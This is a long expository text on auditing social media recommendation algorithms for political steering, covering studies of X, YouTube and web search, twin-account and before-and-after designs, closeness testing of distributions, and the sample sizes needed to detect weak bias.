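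Outsiders can compare a platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds without its help if it offers users both. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected both feeds for 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They asked the users about actual tweets, which gave them a usable measure of stated preference. The political tweets that the algorithm selected tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but were less likely to prefer its political ones.

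Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed these data by account. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning or neutral ones, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner, gained the most. His posts reached 94 participants in the chronological feeds and 179 in the algorithmic ones. The right-leaning advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for attention from Musk, verification status and style of posting, including how agitating the posts were.

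This adjustment helps explain the steering but doesn't remove it. If the algorithm promotes agitating posts and right-leaning accounts write more of them, exposures still shift to the right. Apollo's ranking criteria similarly favoured the system's owners without referring to any airline.

Researchers can create a feed that the platform doesn't offer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked the X feeds of 1,256 participants in their browsers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. This method lets outsiders randomly assign users to feeds, though they can only reorder posts that X has already sent.

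### The August 2026 reports about rage-bait

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the posts that X promotes express the values its users say they hold. It did not measure anger, though news outlets covering the paper in August 2026 reported that X promotes posts that make people angry, especially to Democrats. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Gault (2026) wrote that "X's algorithm learns what you hate and shows you more of it".

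In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and installed a browser extension that recorded both of their feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Because they compared only posts from followed accounts, the wider pool of posts in For You could not produce the result.

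The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and compared this order with other rankings, using a correlation that runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). The average correlation with the values in posts from followed accounts was +0.30, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15 (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the gap between the parties persisted, but it is unclear whether the algorithm works against Republicans' values at all.

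A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and a post can conflict with a user's values without enraging her. For example, a post praising tradition counts as misaligned for a user who ranks tradition low, even if she scrolls past it without reacting.

The researchers proposed rage bait as an explanation. People liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats replied to content that on average did not (a correlation of −0.07, compared with +0.06 for Republicans). Ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X may learn to show them more such posts.

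This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 usable engagements from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a high-powered causal test, and Epstein told 404 Media that he did not want to speculate about why the parties differ. The feeds were also almost two years old when the paper appeared, and X may have changed its ranking since.

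Another possible explanation is simpler and involves no feedback from replies. X most amplified conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, values that conservatives tend to rate more highly. If X promoted posts expressing these values to everyone, its choices would fit Republicans' values better than Democrats' even without personalisation.

### Changing the user's behaviour

The algorithm learns from the user's past choices, so comparing two feeds does not separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's. On YouTube, someone who watches partisan videos gets partisan recommendations, and an auditor who looks only at her history cannot tell which led to the other.

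In 2024 Hosseinmardi and co-authors addressed this problem with what they called counterfactual bots. As Efstratiou and colleagues describe the method, the researchers run bots in pairs. One bot reproduces a real YouTube user's choices, while the other picks at random from the videos that YouTube recommends, to show where the recommendations lead when the user's choices stop.

Suppose the real user watched 30 partisan videos in every 100. If the bot that follows recommendations watches 40, the recommendations are more partisan than the user's own choices. If it watches 20, they are less partisan, and the user must have been passing over milder videos or finding partisan ones by other routes, such as search. In both cases, her recommendations might look alarmingly partisan to an auditor without a second bot for comparison.

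This comparison is limited because people don't choose YouTube videos at random. If each recommendation list had one extreme video among twenty moderate ones, the recommendations would have little effect on the random bot, but a viewer who always picked the extreme video would watch nothing else. The comparison measures the average effect of the recommendations and can miss the extreme videos they offer to someone looking for them.

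Duskin and co-authors used a similar idea in a 2024 audit of Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. Some of their sock puppets used the suggestions to build their networks, and others ignored them. Those that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks, which implies that Twitter's recommender weakened political sorting. In the feeds from February 2023, Efstratiou and colleagues likewise found that users of the same political leaning had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than in their algorithmic ones. A feed can therefore tilt to the right overall while being less of an echo chamber than the feed users would build for themselves.

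### Changing one visible attribute

Comparing real users of different ages cannot show how a platform responds to age, because 55-year-olds and 25-year-olds also behave differently. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to separate the effects of age and behavior. A language model operated 1,120 new accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

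The researchers wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic traits drawn from census data with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. Twenty kept the persona's original profile, and three other groups of 20 each differed from it in one attribute. The researchers changed age through the date of birth given to X, gender through the display name, and location through the IP address. X receives the date of birth directly, but the researchers could not confirm that it infers gender from a name.

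Before the study began, the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose accounts to follow from X's own suggestions. The schedule was then eight ten-minute sessions a day, four on each feed. For every post, the model decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, and it was told to choose something other than ignoring at least once every five posts. The study's accounts never posted or replied. Together they recorded over 200,000 exposures, an average of fewer than 200 per account.

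The quantity of interest for persona p and changed attribute k is

τ(p, k) = E[Y | attribute k changed, persona p] − E[Y | original profile, persona p]

Y is a summary of what an account saw, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is the average over all the feeds that X might have served. Both terms of the difference use the same instructions, but the accounts' actions may differ. If X shows more toxic posts to an account with an older stated age, the model reacts to those posts, and X then responds to what the model does. The estimate includes these knock-on effects, which is correct if the aim is to know what a user would end up seeing.

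#### For You compared with Following

Morosini and colleagues first compared the two feeds across all accounts. The lifts in the table follow from their shares and ratios.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification ratio in For You (95% interval) | Implied lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) | +3.5 |
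| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) | −0.4 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) | +1.5 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) | +4.5 |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% (−6.1 to +16.7) | +2.2 |

Toxic posts had the highest ratio but added only about 1.5 posts per 100, while political posts added more than 5 despite a much lower ratio. The interval for left-leaning posts includes zero, so the study does not establish whether X amplified or demoted them overall.

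X also influenced the Following feed, because the accounts followed users chosen from X's suggestions. Right-leaning posts were already more than twice as common in that feed as left-leaning ones. If the suggestions leaned right, the amplification ratio omits that part of the steering.

The averages also hide large differences between personas. X amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts, with no significant change for right-leaning ones (−4.0%). It amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups, 22.3% and 24.5%. Left-leaning posts showed no significant change for left-leaning accounts but fell by 17.0% for right-leaning ones. Posts by widely followed authors fell by 11.0% for left-leaning accounts and rose by 38.4% for right-leaning ones, but an auditor who saw only the overall change of +3.4% would conclude that an author's reach had no effect.

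These results bear on the rage-bait explanation. Left-leaning accounts got a much larger increase in toxic posts even though none of the 1,120 accounts ever replied to anything. Toxic content is not the same as content that conflicts with a user's values, and opening the replies may itself count as engagement. Still, a party difference can evidently arise on X without users arguing in the replies.

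#### Age, gender and location

For the attribute comparisons, the researchers switched from the ratio to the lift because many accounts saw no toxic posts in their Following feed on a given day. They first estimated the average effect of each attribute over all 14 personas, accounting for the direction of each change, such as whether it made the user older or younger. Three attributes and six types of post gave 18 tests.

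Two of the 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. An older stated age raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.80 points (p = 0.031), and a more urban location lowered the lift for polarising posts by 1.60 points (p = 0.024). Neither is significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results an auditor declares significant. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 18, about 0.003, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Both p-values are well above their thresholds.

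A small average could mean that these attributes have no effect on what X shows, or that they have opposite effects for different personas. The researchers therefore estimated the effects separately for each persona. Of the 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each type of post, they also ran a joint F-test of whether the 42 estimates (14 personas times three attributes) were further from zero than noise would make them. F should be close to 1 if every true effect is zero. It ranged from 1.49 for polarising posts to 2.02 for left-leaning ones, and all six tests remained significant after correction.

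The paper describes this as evidence that the effects vary between personas, but the tests reject only the hypothesis that all the effects are zero. That hypothesis would also be false if every persona responded to age in the same way, and the estimates would then have opposite signs because some personas became older and others younger. This explanation is unlikely for most types of post, because the pooled estimates account for the direction of the change and are close to zero. It is harder to dismiss for polarising posts, where the joint test was weakest and the pooled effect of location was among the largest.

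Morosini and colleagues call the subgroup analysis exploratory and base their case for varying effects on the joint tests, not individual estimates. They are right to be cautious. If an account's exposures were split evenly, it saw fewer than 100 posts in each feed over the whole study, and perhaps three or four of those in the Following feed were toxic. Twenty such accounts are too few to establish how X treats one persona when its age changes. Better evidence would require more accounts or tests designed for effects that cancel out, which a later section describes.

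Any tendency of the language model, GPT-4o, to like certain posts affects the original and altered profiles alike, so a constant bias cancels out when the researchers subtract one profile's results from the other's. The bias does not cancel out if X responds to age differently depending on what a user likes, and the joint tests suggest this kind of interaction. The accounts were also new, so X may have weighted profile details differently than it would for an established user.

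## Differential audits and formal tests of two feeds

In a differential audit, the auditor sends matched inputs to a system through two versions, dates, places or access points and tests whether the outputs differ. She might run the same 100 searches from Boston and from Seattle, or replay one viewing history before and after an update. The null hypothesis is that both sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The audits in the previous sections mostly compared one quantity at a time, such as the share of toxic posts. Testing whole distributions can also reveal a shift the auditor did not think to look for, but it needs more data.

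### Twin accounts

Two identical requests often return different results, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference to expect from noise. The simplest way to measure this is to run one of the accounts twice. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues did this on Google and Bing in late 2012 and early 2013 (*Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, 2017).

The researchers first removed as much noise as they could. Search companies constantly update their indexes, and their data centres can return different results for the same query. They therefore sent each query from all accounts at the same time, to the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses. Earlier searches also affected later ones. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten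 minutes, so they left 11 minutes between queries.

The researchers used twin accounts to measure the remaining noise. To test the effect of gender, for example, they created one account with the gender "male", one with "other" and two with "female". Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so the male account's results counted as personalised only if they differed from the female accounts' results by more than that.

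They also recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, who each ran 80 searches while two fresh accounts ran the same searches. Averaged over positions on the results page, a user's result differed from a fresh account's more often than the two fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. If the fresh accounts differed from each other at 5% of positions, for example, Google users would have differed from them at 16.7%, and an auditor with only one fresh account would have attributed the full 16.7% to personalisation.

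Some of the 11.7 points measured for Google may come from a difference in connection. For technical reasons, the users' searches were unencrypted and the fresh accounts' searches were encrypted. In a pilot, the results of two encrypted browsers had an overlap of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.95 between encrypted and unencrypted browsers. Hannák and colleagues concluded that noise mattered more than encryption. This holds for the order of the results, which was noisy even between the encrypted browsers, but not for which results appeared.

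In the controlled experiments, accounts ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the IP address's location produced differences beyond the noise. Age, gender, browser and search history did not.

A single pair of twin accounts can give a wrong estimate of the noise. Suppose a search company places one account in ten in a long-running experiment that reorders its results. There is an 81% chance that neither twin is in the experiment. The noise estimate is then too low, and if a male account happens to be in the experiment, its different results seem to be caused by gender. There is an 18% chance that exactly one twin is in the experiment, which makes the estimate too high and could hide a real effect. Running five or ten twins would show how much identical accounts vary.

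### Total variation distance

To compare two distributions, the auditor needs a single number for how far apart they are. The usual choice is the total variation distance. If a type of item makes up a share pᵢ of one feed and qᵢ of the other,

d = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃| + …)

Suppose one feed is 50% entertainment, 30% sport and 20% politics, and another is 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.10. To turn one feed into the other, the platform would have to replace 10 posts in every 100. At that distance, someone who sees one post, equally likely to come from either feed, can guess its origin correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

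A distance of 0.01 means one replaced post in every 100, like the small change for 10 million users in the earlier example.

### Closeness testing

Closeness testing is the problem of deciding, from samples, whether two unknown distributions are identical or at least a given distance apart. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved how many samples this takes, up to a constant factor, and gave a simple test that achieves it. The auditor draws about the same number of items from each feed and counts how often each type appears, Xᵢ times in one sample and Yᵢ times in the other. She then adds up, over all the types that appear,

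[(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)] ÷ (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

If the feeds are identical, each appearance of a type is equally likely to be in either sample, like a coin toss. After 12 tosses, the squared gap between heads and tails is 12 on average, so subtracting the number of appearances, Xᵢ + Yᵢ, makes the expected total zero. A type that appears six times in each sample contributes (0 − 12)/12 = −1, and one that appears nine times in one and three times in the other contributes (36 − 12)/12 = +2. The auditor declares a difference if the total is too large to be noise.

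A type that appears only once contributes zero, because a single appearance is no evidence of a difference, so all the evidence comes from types that appear repeatedly. With k equally common types, repeats start to appear after roughly √k draws, which is also why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. The sample sizes below can therefore be much smaller than the number of types.

The table gives the sample sizes for k types and a distance e. It uses results proved or collected by Chan and colleagues and by Canonne, Jain and colleagues in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021). These results omit constant factors, so the numbers are only orders of magnitude.

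| Task | Sample size | k = 10,000, e = 0.1 | k = 10,000, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a feed with a known baseline | √k ÷ e² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compare two unknown feeds | The larger of k^(2/3) ÷ e^(4/3) and √k ÷ e² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compare two feeds, ignoring differences up to half of e | k ÷ (e² × log k) | 110,000 | 11,000,000 |
| Estimate every item's share | k ÷ e² | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

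Detecting a shift of one post in 100 takes about 100 times as much data as detecting a shift of ten in 100. For comparison, the 1,120 accounts in the X audit described earlier recorded a little over 200,000 exposures in total. With 10,000 types, the two expressions for unknown feeds are equal at a distance of 0.1. At smaller distances √k ÷ e² is larger, and the same expression applies to a known baseline, so not knowing the baseline makes little difference here.

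Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% increases the required sample by only about half, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020).

#### Tolerating small differences

The first two rows of the table assume that the feeds are identical if there is no steering, but real feeds almost never are. Two data centres with slightly different indexes produce different distributions, and with enough data the auditor will detect this harmless difference and may mistake it for steering. Statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality for this reason.

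A tolerant test ignores distances up to some smaller value and detects distances of at least e. If the smaller value is half of e, the required sample size grows almost in proportion to the number of types. In the example, it rises about elevenfold. Intuitively, the auditor now has to estimate the size of the difference instead of just detecting one, which requires data on a large share of the types.

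Canonne and colleagues show that a test can tolerate small differences without increasing the order of the sample size. With 10,000 types, an auditor looking for a distance of 0.1 can ignore differences of up to about 0.01, but one looking for a distance of 0.01 can ignore only about 0.001. A weak bias is therefore hard to detect in a system whose harmless variation is nearly as large. Twins can help her judge that variation, but measuring the distance between two twins' distributions precisely is about as hard as the tolerant test itself.

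#### Fewer types

Grouping items greatly reduces the number of observations the auditor needs. With ten topics instead of 10,000 separate items, detecting a distance of 0.1 takes about 300 observations, and detecting a distance of 0.01 takes about 30,000. With only two groups, such as political and other posts, the problem becomes a comparison of two proportions, which the next section covers.

However, grouping can shrink the distance but never increase it. If a platform replaces one candidate's posts with a rival's, an auditor who counts both as "politics" will find no change. Grouping also brings back the need to guess where the steering is.

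All these results assume independent observations, but posts in one feed are not independent, so an audit of real feeds needs more data than the table indicates.

### Turning a rule into a test

A regulator who bans a platform from treating two kinds of user differently has to say how much difference is allowed. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two inputs", where the inputs might be two users who are identical except for their sexual orientation. A platform complies if nobody could confidently tell, from any decisions the two users made after viewing their feeds, that the platform had treated them differently.

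The auditor never observes decisions. She relies on the fact that the platform's treatment of a user can influence decisions only through the feed, so it is enough to compare the feeds. Cen and Shah model each feed as m independent draws from a distribution with a few unknown parameters. The auditor estimates the parameters from each feed and checks whether the estimates are too far apart to be noise. If the only parameter is the share of political posts, she declares a violation when

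(s − s′)² ÷ [s × (1 − s)] ≥ 2c ÷ m

Here s and s′ are the shares in the two feeds, and c is 3.84 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the earlier example, two accounts received 15 and 19 political posts out of 100. The left side is 0.013 and the right side is 0.077, so the platform passes. It would fail if the second account received at least 25.

Users differ in how easily a feed influences them, so Cen and Shah consider a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed exactly. Real users are more stubborn or pay less attention. Under the model's assumptions, if the two feeds would not lead the most gullible user to detectably different beliefs, they should not do so for any other user.

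The mathematical guarantee is only that, for long feeds, the test will rarely flag a platform that treats both users alike. A platform that treats them differently can still pass. By the earlier calculation, a test on two feeds of 100 posts would miss a difference between rates of 15% and 19% about eight times in nine.

The effects of such a gap can add up across a population. Cen and Shah might call the gap harmless because nobody could detect its influence on a decision, but that is reasonable only for a single user. If the extra political posts raise the probability that a user votes for some candidate from 50% to 51%, no one could infer this from her vote, but among 10 million such users it means about 100,000 extra votes. A standard based on what is detectable in one person's decisions therefore permits weak distributed steering almost by definition, unless the auditor also pools results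 across users.

Varied feeds make the test easier to pass. If political posts make up about half of the first feed instead of 15%, the gap at which the platform fails rises from 10 posts in 100 to 14. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives a platform that wants freedom to personalise a reason to show more diverse content. But a platform could also hide steering by adding variety that has little to do with users' interests.

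### A baseline from the user's own choices

A rule that compares pairs of users cannot detect a bias that affects everyone equally. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) adapt the test to compare each user's feed with a baseline feed for the same user. They divide the available content into posts the user has in some sense consented to, such as those from friends and accounts she follows, and material the platform injects, such as advertisements and suggested posts. Their default baseline is a random draw from the posts she has consented to, though a chronological feed would also work.

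The baseline is based on the user's choices partly because of American law. According to the paper, courts would probably strike down rules that define acceptable content for everyone, and this baseline avoids such rules. The paper acknowledges a limitation, which is that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories. Platforms also influence the baseline by suggesting whom to follow.

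For each test user, who may be invented, the auditor obtains both feeds and shuffles them so that she does not know which is which. She then estimates the parameters of each and applies the test in both directions. The platform fails if any user's feeds differ too much, so testing many users requires a stricter threshold. If the auditor tests 100 users at the 5% level, a compliant platform has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one test. To keep the overall risk at 5%, she must test each user at about the 0.05% level. In the example with 15 political posts, the platform would then fail only if the second feed had about 33, instead of 25.

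How much two feeds can differ before they fail the test also depends on their length. Cen and colleagues illustrate their standard with two coins. If each is tossed ten times and they land heads five and eight times, the difference is not enough to fail. If each is tossed 100 times and they land heads 50 and 80 times, it is, although the observed rates are the same. A rule requiring similar feeds therefore leaves the required similarity undefined unless it specifies how many posts to compare.

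The procedure needs only black-box access, but that access must be unusually broad. The platform must let the auditor enter any user profile and must also run the baseline algorithm for her. She then has to trust that both algorithms behave as they do for real users, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Averaging over users and time

Huleihel and Refael (2024) object in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* that a standard based on the most gullible user is too sensitive. Such a user may not exist, so the auditor could raise many false alarms, and people could create gullible fake accounts to make a platform fail the audit. They also point out that a platform could comply during the audit and stop afterwards.

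They propose following each user's feed through time and averaging over users. In their model, the next item in a feed depends on the current one. A user who has just watched a video about vaccines might have a 30% chance of getting another in her actual feed and a 10% chance in a reference feed chosen purely for her benefit. For each user, the auditor takes the largest total variation distance between the two feeds' distributions of the next item, across all types of current item. She then averages these distances over users. The platform passes if the average is below a lower limit and fails if it is above an upper one, which makes this a tolerant closeness test.

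Opposite shifts do not cancel in this average, because a distance cannot be negative. But a large shift that affects very few users barely raises it. If the platform changes half of the feed for one user in 1,000, the average rises by only 0.0005.

Huleihel and Refael also prove how much data is sufficient, starting with a simpler version in which items are independent. If the auditor tolerates no difference, their test needs fewer items from each user as the number of users grows. In the example with 10,000 types and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 55,000 items for a single user and about 450 each for 10,000 users, allowing a 5% chance of error and again ignoring constants. If the auditor tolerates differences of 0.01, however, the formula gives about 20,000 items per user, however many users there are. This is an upper bound, so a better test might need fewer.

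The version that follows feeds through time needs much more data, because the auditor has to see what comes after every type of item, including rare ones. Suppose she uses just 20 topics, and one of them makes up 1% of a user's feed. Detecting a distance of 0.1 after that topic takes about 450 appearances, or 45,000 items. A user who sees 100 posts a day would need about 450 days to see that many, and the platform will have changed its algorithm in that time.

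Huleihel and Refael acknowledge that an auditor may struggle to get both feeds. The reference feed is harder to get, since no platform can readily produce the feed it would have shown if it considered only the user's interests. For now, the framework is more useful for working out what data a regulator should demand than for running an audit from outside the platform.

### Before and after a change

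Outsiders without access to two versions of a system can compare one system at two dates. Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump on X on 13 July 2024, shortly after someone tried to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's posts from 1 January to 25 October 2024 with those of other prominent political accounts, and reported a sudden break in engagement with Musk's account around the date of the endorsement.

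| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column is the ratio of the other two. For example, Musk's view counts grew by a factor of 2.38 and the others' by a factor of 1.57, so the ratio is 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52.

Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the researchers located the break with a cumulative-sum method, which adds up deviations from the average over time so that a lasting change appears as a bend in the running total. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the other accounts' change from Musk's to remove anything that affected all of them equally. They found that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million extra views.

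The subtraction works only if Musk's views would otherwise have risen by the same number as everyone else's. This is unlikely, because his posts already averaged about 4.43 million more views than theirs. If his views had grown by 57% like the others', he would have gained about 2.5 million more views than they did. By this rough calculation, proportional growth could account for about 40% of the extra views. The comparison of growth rates in the table avoids this problem, and it still shows Musk's views growing much faster than the others'.

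It is harder to tell whether X changed its algorithm or users changed their behaviour. The attempted assassination and the endorsement happened on the same day, and both gave people reasons to look at political posts, and at Musk's in particular. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post, notes that the researchers' report, which had not been peer reviewed, never mentions the assassination attempt. A comparison group controls for a general rise in political interest, but not for a rise in interest in Musk. Kamala Harris, who was in the comparison group, became the Democratic candidate soon afterwards, which would have raised the group's figures and made Musk's advantage look smaller.

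A past incident gives some reason to suspect the algorithm. Graham and Andrejevic recall that in 2023 Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one of President Biden's outperformed his. They also say that outsiders cannot know whether X boosted his posts again.

The evidence for a partisan change is weaker. The researchers compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts, and found a break on 14 July. Iyer reports that the Republican accounts gained 952,300 additional views, but that retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Pixel Envy notes that the Democrats were all politicians or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Graham later wrote that right-leaning accounts gained "significantly greater visibility" after 13 July, a stronger claim than ten poorly matched accounts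 can support.

This study lacks the matched inputs of a true differential audit. Musk's posts in August differed from those in June, and view counts again reflect users' behaviour as well as the ranking. Accounts with fixed behaviour that recorded their feeds throughout the summer would have provided better evidence, especially if they had also recorded how high each post ranked. Separating Musk's posts by subject would also help. A boost to his account should raise views of his posts about rockets as well as those about Trump, while public interest in the election should mostly raise views of the posts about Trump.

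Even with matched inputs, a difference is hard to attribute to one change because platforms change so often. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists Musk's announcements that X's algorithm would be updated every 24 to 48 hours, that it had a major overhaul in December 2024, and that a version of the language model Grok would replace it. An audit that spans several months may therefore compare averages over dozens of versions.

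Baselines also go out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that the findings of one-off audits often held only for a short time. An auditor who hears of an update and compares today's feed with last year's study will probably find a difference whether or not the update had any effect. To attribute the difference to the update, she needs accounts that were already running shortly before the update, and twin accounts to show how much the feed normally changes from week to week.

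## How many observations a weak bias requires

If an auditor sorts posts into only two types, such as political posts and all others, the number of posts she needs depends mainly on how small a shift in their shares she wants to detect. Halving the shift quadruples the sample, so a weak bias takes many more posts to detect than a strong one. The figures here are for the standard test; limits that hold for every possible test come later.

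### Comparing two shares

Suppose the auditor records n exposures in each of two groups, or arms, and about a share p of them are political. If the exposures are independent, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, she declares a bias when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the platform really shifts the share by d, half of all audits will observe a difference smaller than d. A true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would therefore pass the threshold only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

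n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The constant 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding it. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a slightly more exact formula that uses each arm's own share. For 90% power, the constant rises to 10.5, according to *The experimental design of postmortem studies*, so the auditor needs about a third more data.

If 15% of posts are political, detecting a shift of 1 percentage point takes about 20,000 exposures per arm, and detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes about 2 million. The two accounts in the first section had 15 and 19 political posts out of 100, and reliably detecting even that 4-point gap would take nearly 1,400 posts from each account.

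Detecting a shift of a given number of percentage points takes fewer exposures when the content is rare, because a small share varies less by chance. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed in the X audit, and at that level a 1-point shift takes about 6,000 exposures per arm to detect. But that shift is a relative change of about a quarter. Detecting a relative change of 10% takes about 9,000 exposures per arm for political posts at 15% and about 39,000 for toxic posts at 3.9%.

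Knowing exactly what the share would be without steering helps the auditor a little. She then needs only one arm, with half as many exposures as each arm would otherwise need.

### Correlation within an account

Exposures within one feed are correlated. An account that has received several political posts is more likely than other accounts to receive another, because the platform has inferred an interest in politics or the account follows people who post about it. Statisticians measure this correlation with the intra-class correlation, r, which is the fraction of the variation between exposures that comes from differences between accounts. If political posts make up 15% of exposures on average, an r of 0.05 means that the underlying shares of political posts for identically treated accounts typically differ from that average by about 8 percentage points.

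If each account contributes m exposures, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 200 exposures per account and an r of 0.05, the factor is 10.95, so the 200 posts from one account carry about as much information as 18 independent posts. Detecting the 1-point shift takes about 219,000 exposures per arm instead of 20,000, or about 1,100 accounts per arm.

Longer scrolling barely reduces the number of accounts:

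| Exposures per account | Accounts per arm | Exposures per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,950 | 39,000 |
| 100 | 1,190 | 119,000 |
| 200 | 1,095 | 219,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,019 | 1,019,000 |
| No limit | 1,000 | No limit |

The minimum of 1,000 is the original sample size multiplied by r. With unlimited scrolling, an auditor would know each account's share of political posts exactly, but the shares would still differ between accounts by about 8 percentage points, and only more accounts can average out this variation.

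Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole hospitals or villages instead of patients. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* states that such a trial is feasible only if the number of clusters per arm is greater than the sample size for independent patients multiplied by r. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* reports a required sample of 139 people per arm before allowing for clustering, and assumes an r of 0.03. The product is 4.2, so the trial needed at least five clusters per arm, however many people each one enrolled.

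The value of r is often a guess. The protocol for a Vietnamese trial, *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, assumed 0.05, the top of the usual range in health research, because no estimate existed for its main measure. Feeds may well have a higher value, since personalisation is meant to make accounts differ. If r is 0.10, an audit with 1,100 accounts per arm and 200 exposures each has about 53% power to detect the 1-point shift, instead of the 80% it would have if r were 0.05.

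A wrong guess about the intracluster correlation does the most harm when a study relies on a few large clusters. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives an example in which the planners assume a correlation of 0.005 but the true value is 0.01. Power falls from 80% to 70.8% with five clusters per arm, but only to 77.7% with 20. A sock-puppet audit with a handful of accounts and very long feeds is more like the five-cluster case.

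The auditor needs fewer observations if she compares each account with itself. She can record the same accounts before and after a change, or compare two feeds from each account. Either way, stable differences between accounts cancel out. The remaining variation is in how the accounts respond to the change, and it may be much smaller than those differences.

### Labelling errors

The auditor also needs to know which posts are political, and a classifier used to label them makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the fraction of political posts that it labels as political, and its specificity is the fraction of other posts that it labels as not political.

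Suppose both are 90%. If 15% of posts are political, the classifier finds 13.5 of every 15 and wrongly adds 8.5 of the other 85, so the auditor records 22%. If the true share rises to 16%, she records 22.8%. The 1-point shift has shrunk to 0.8 points. In general,

measured shift = true shift × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The smaller shift raises the required sample by a factor of 1.56, and the extra noise from a recorded share of 22% instead of 15% raises it by a further factor of 1.35. The auditor therefore needs about 2.1 times as many exposures, or 42,000 per arm. She can divide the measured shift by 0.8 to estimate its true size, but the division widens the confidence interval in the same proportion and does not recover the lost power.

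The same classifier's errors matter more when the content is rare. If 3.9% of posts are toxic, almost three quarters of the posts it flags are not toxic, and the required sample rises nearly fivefold.

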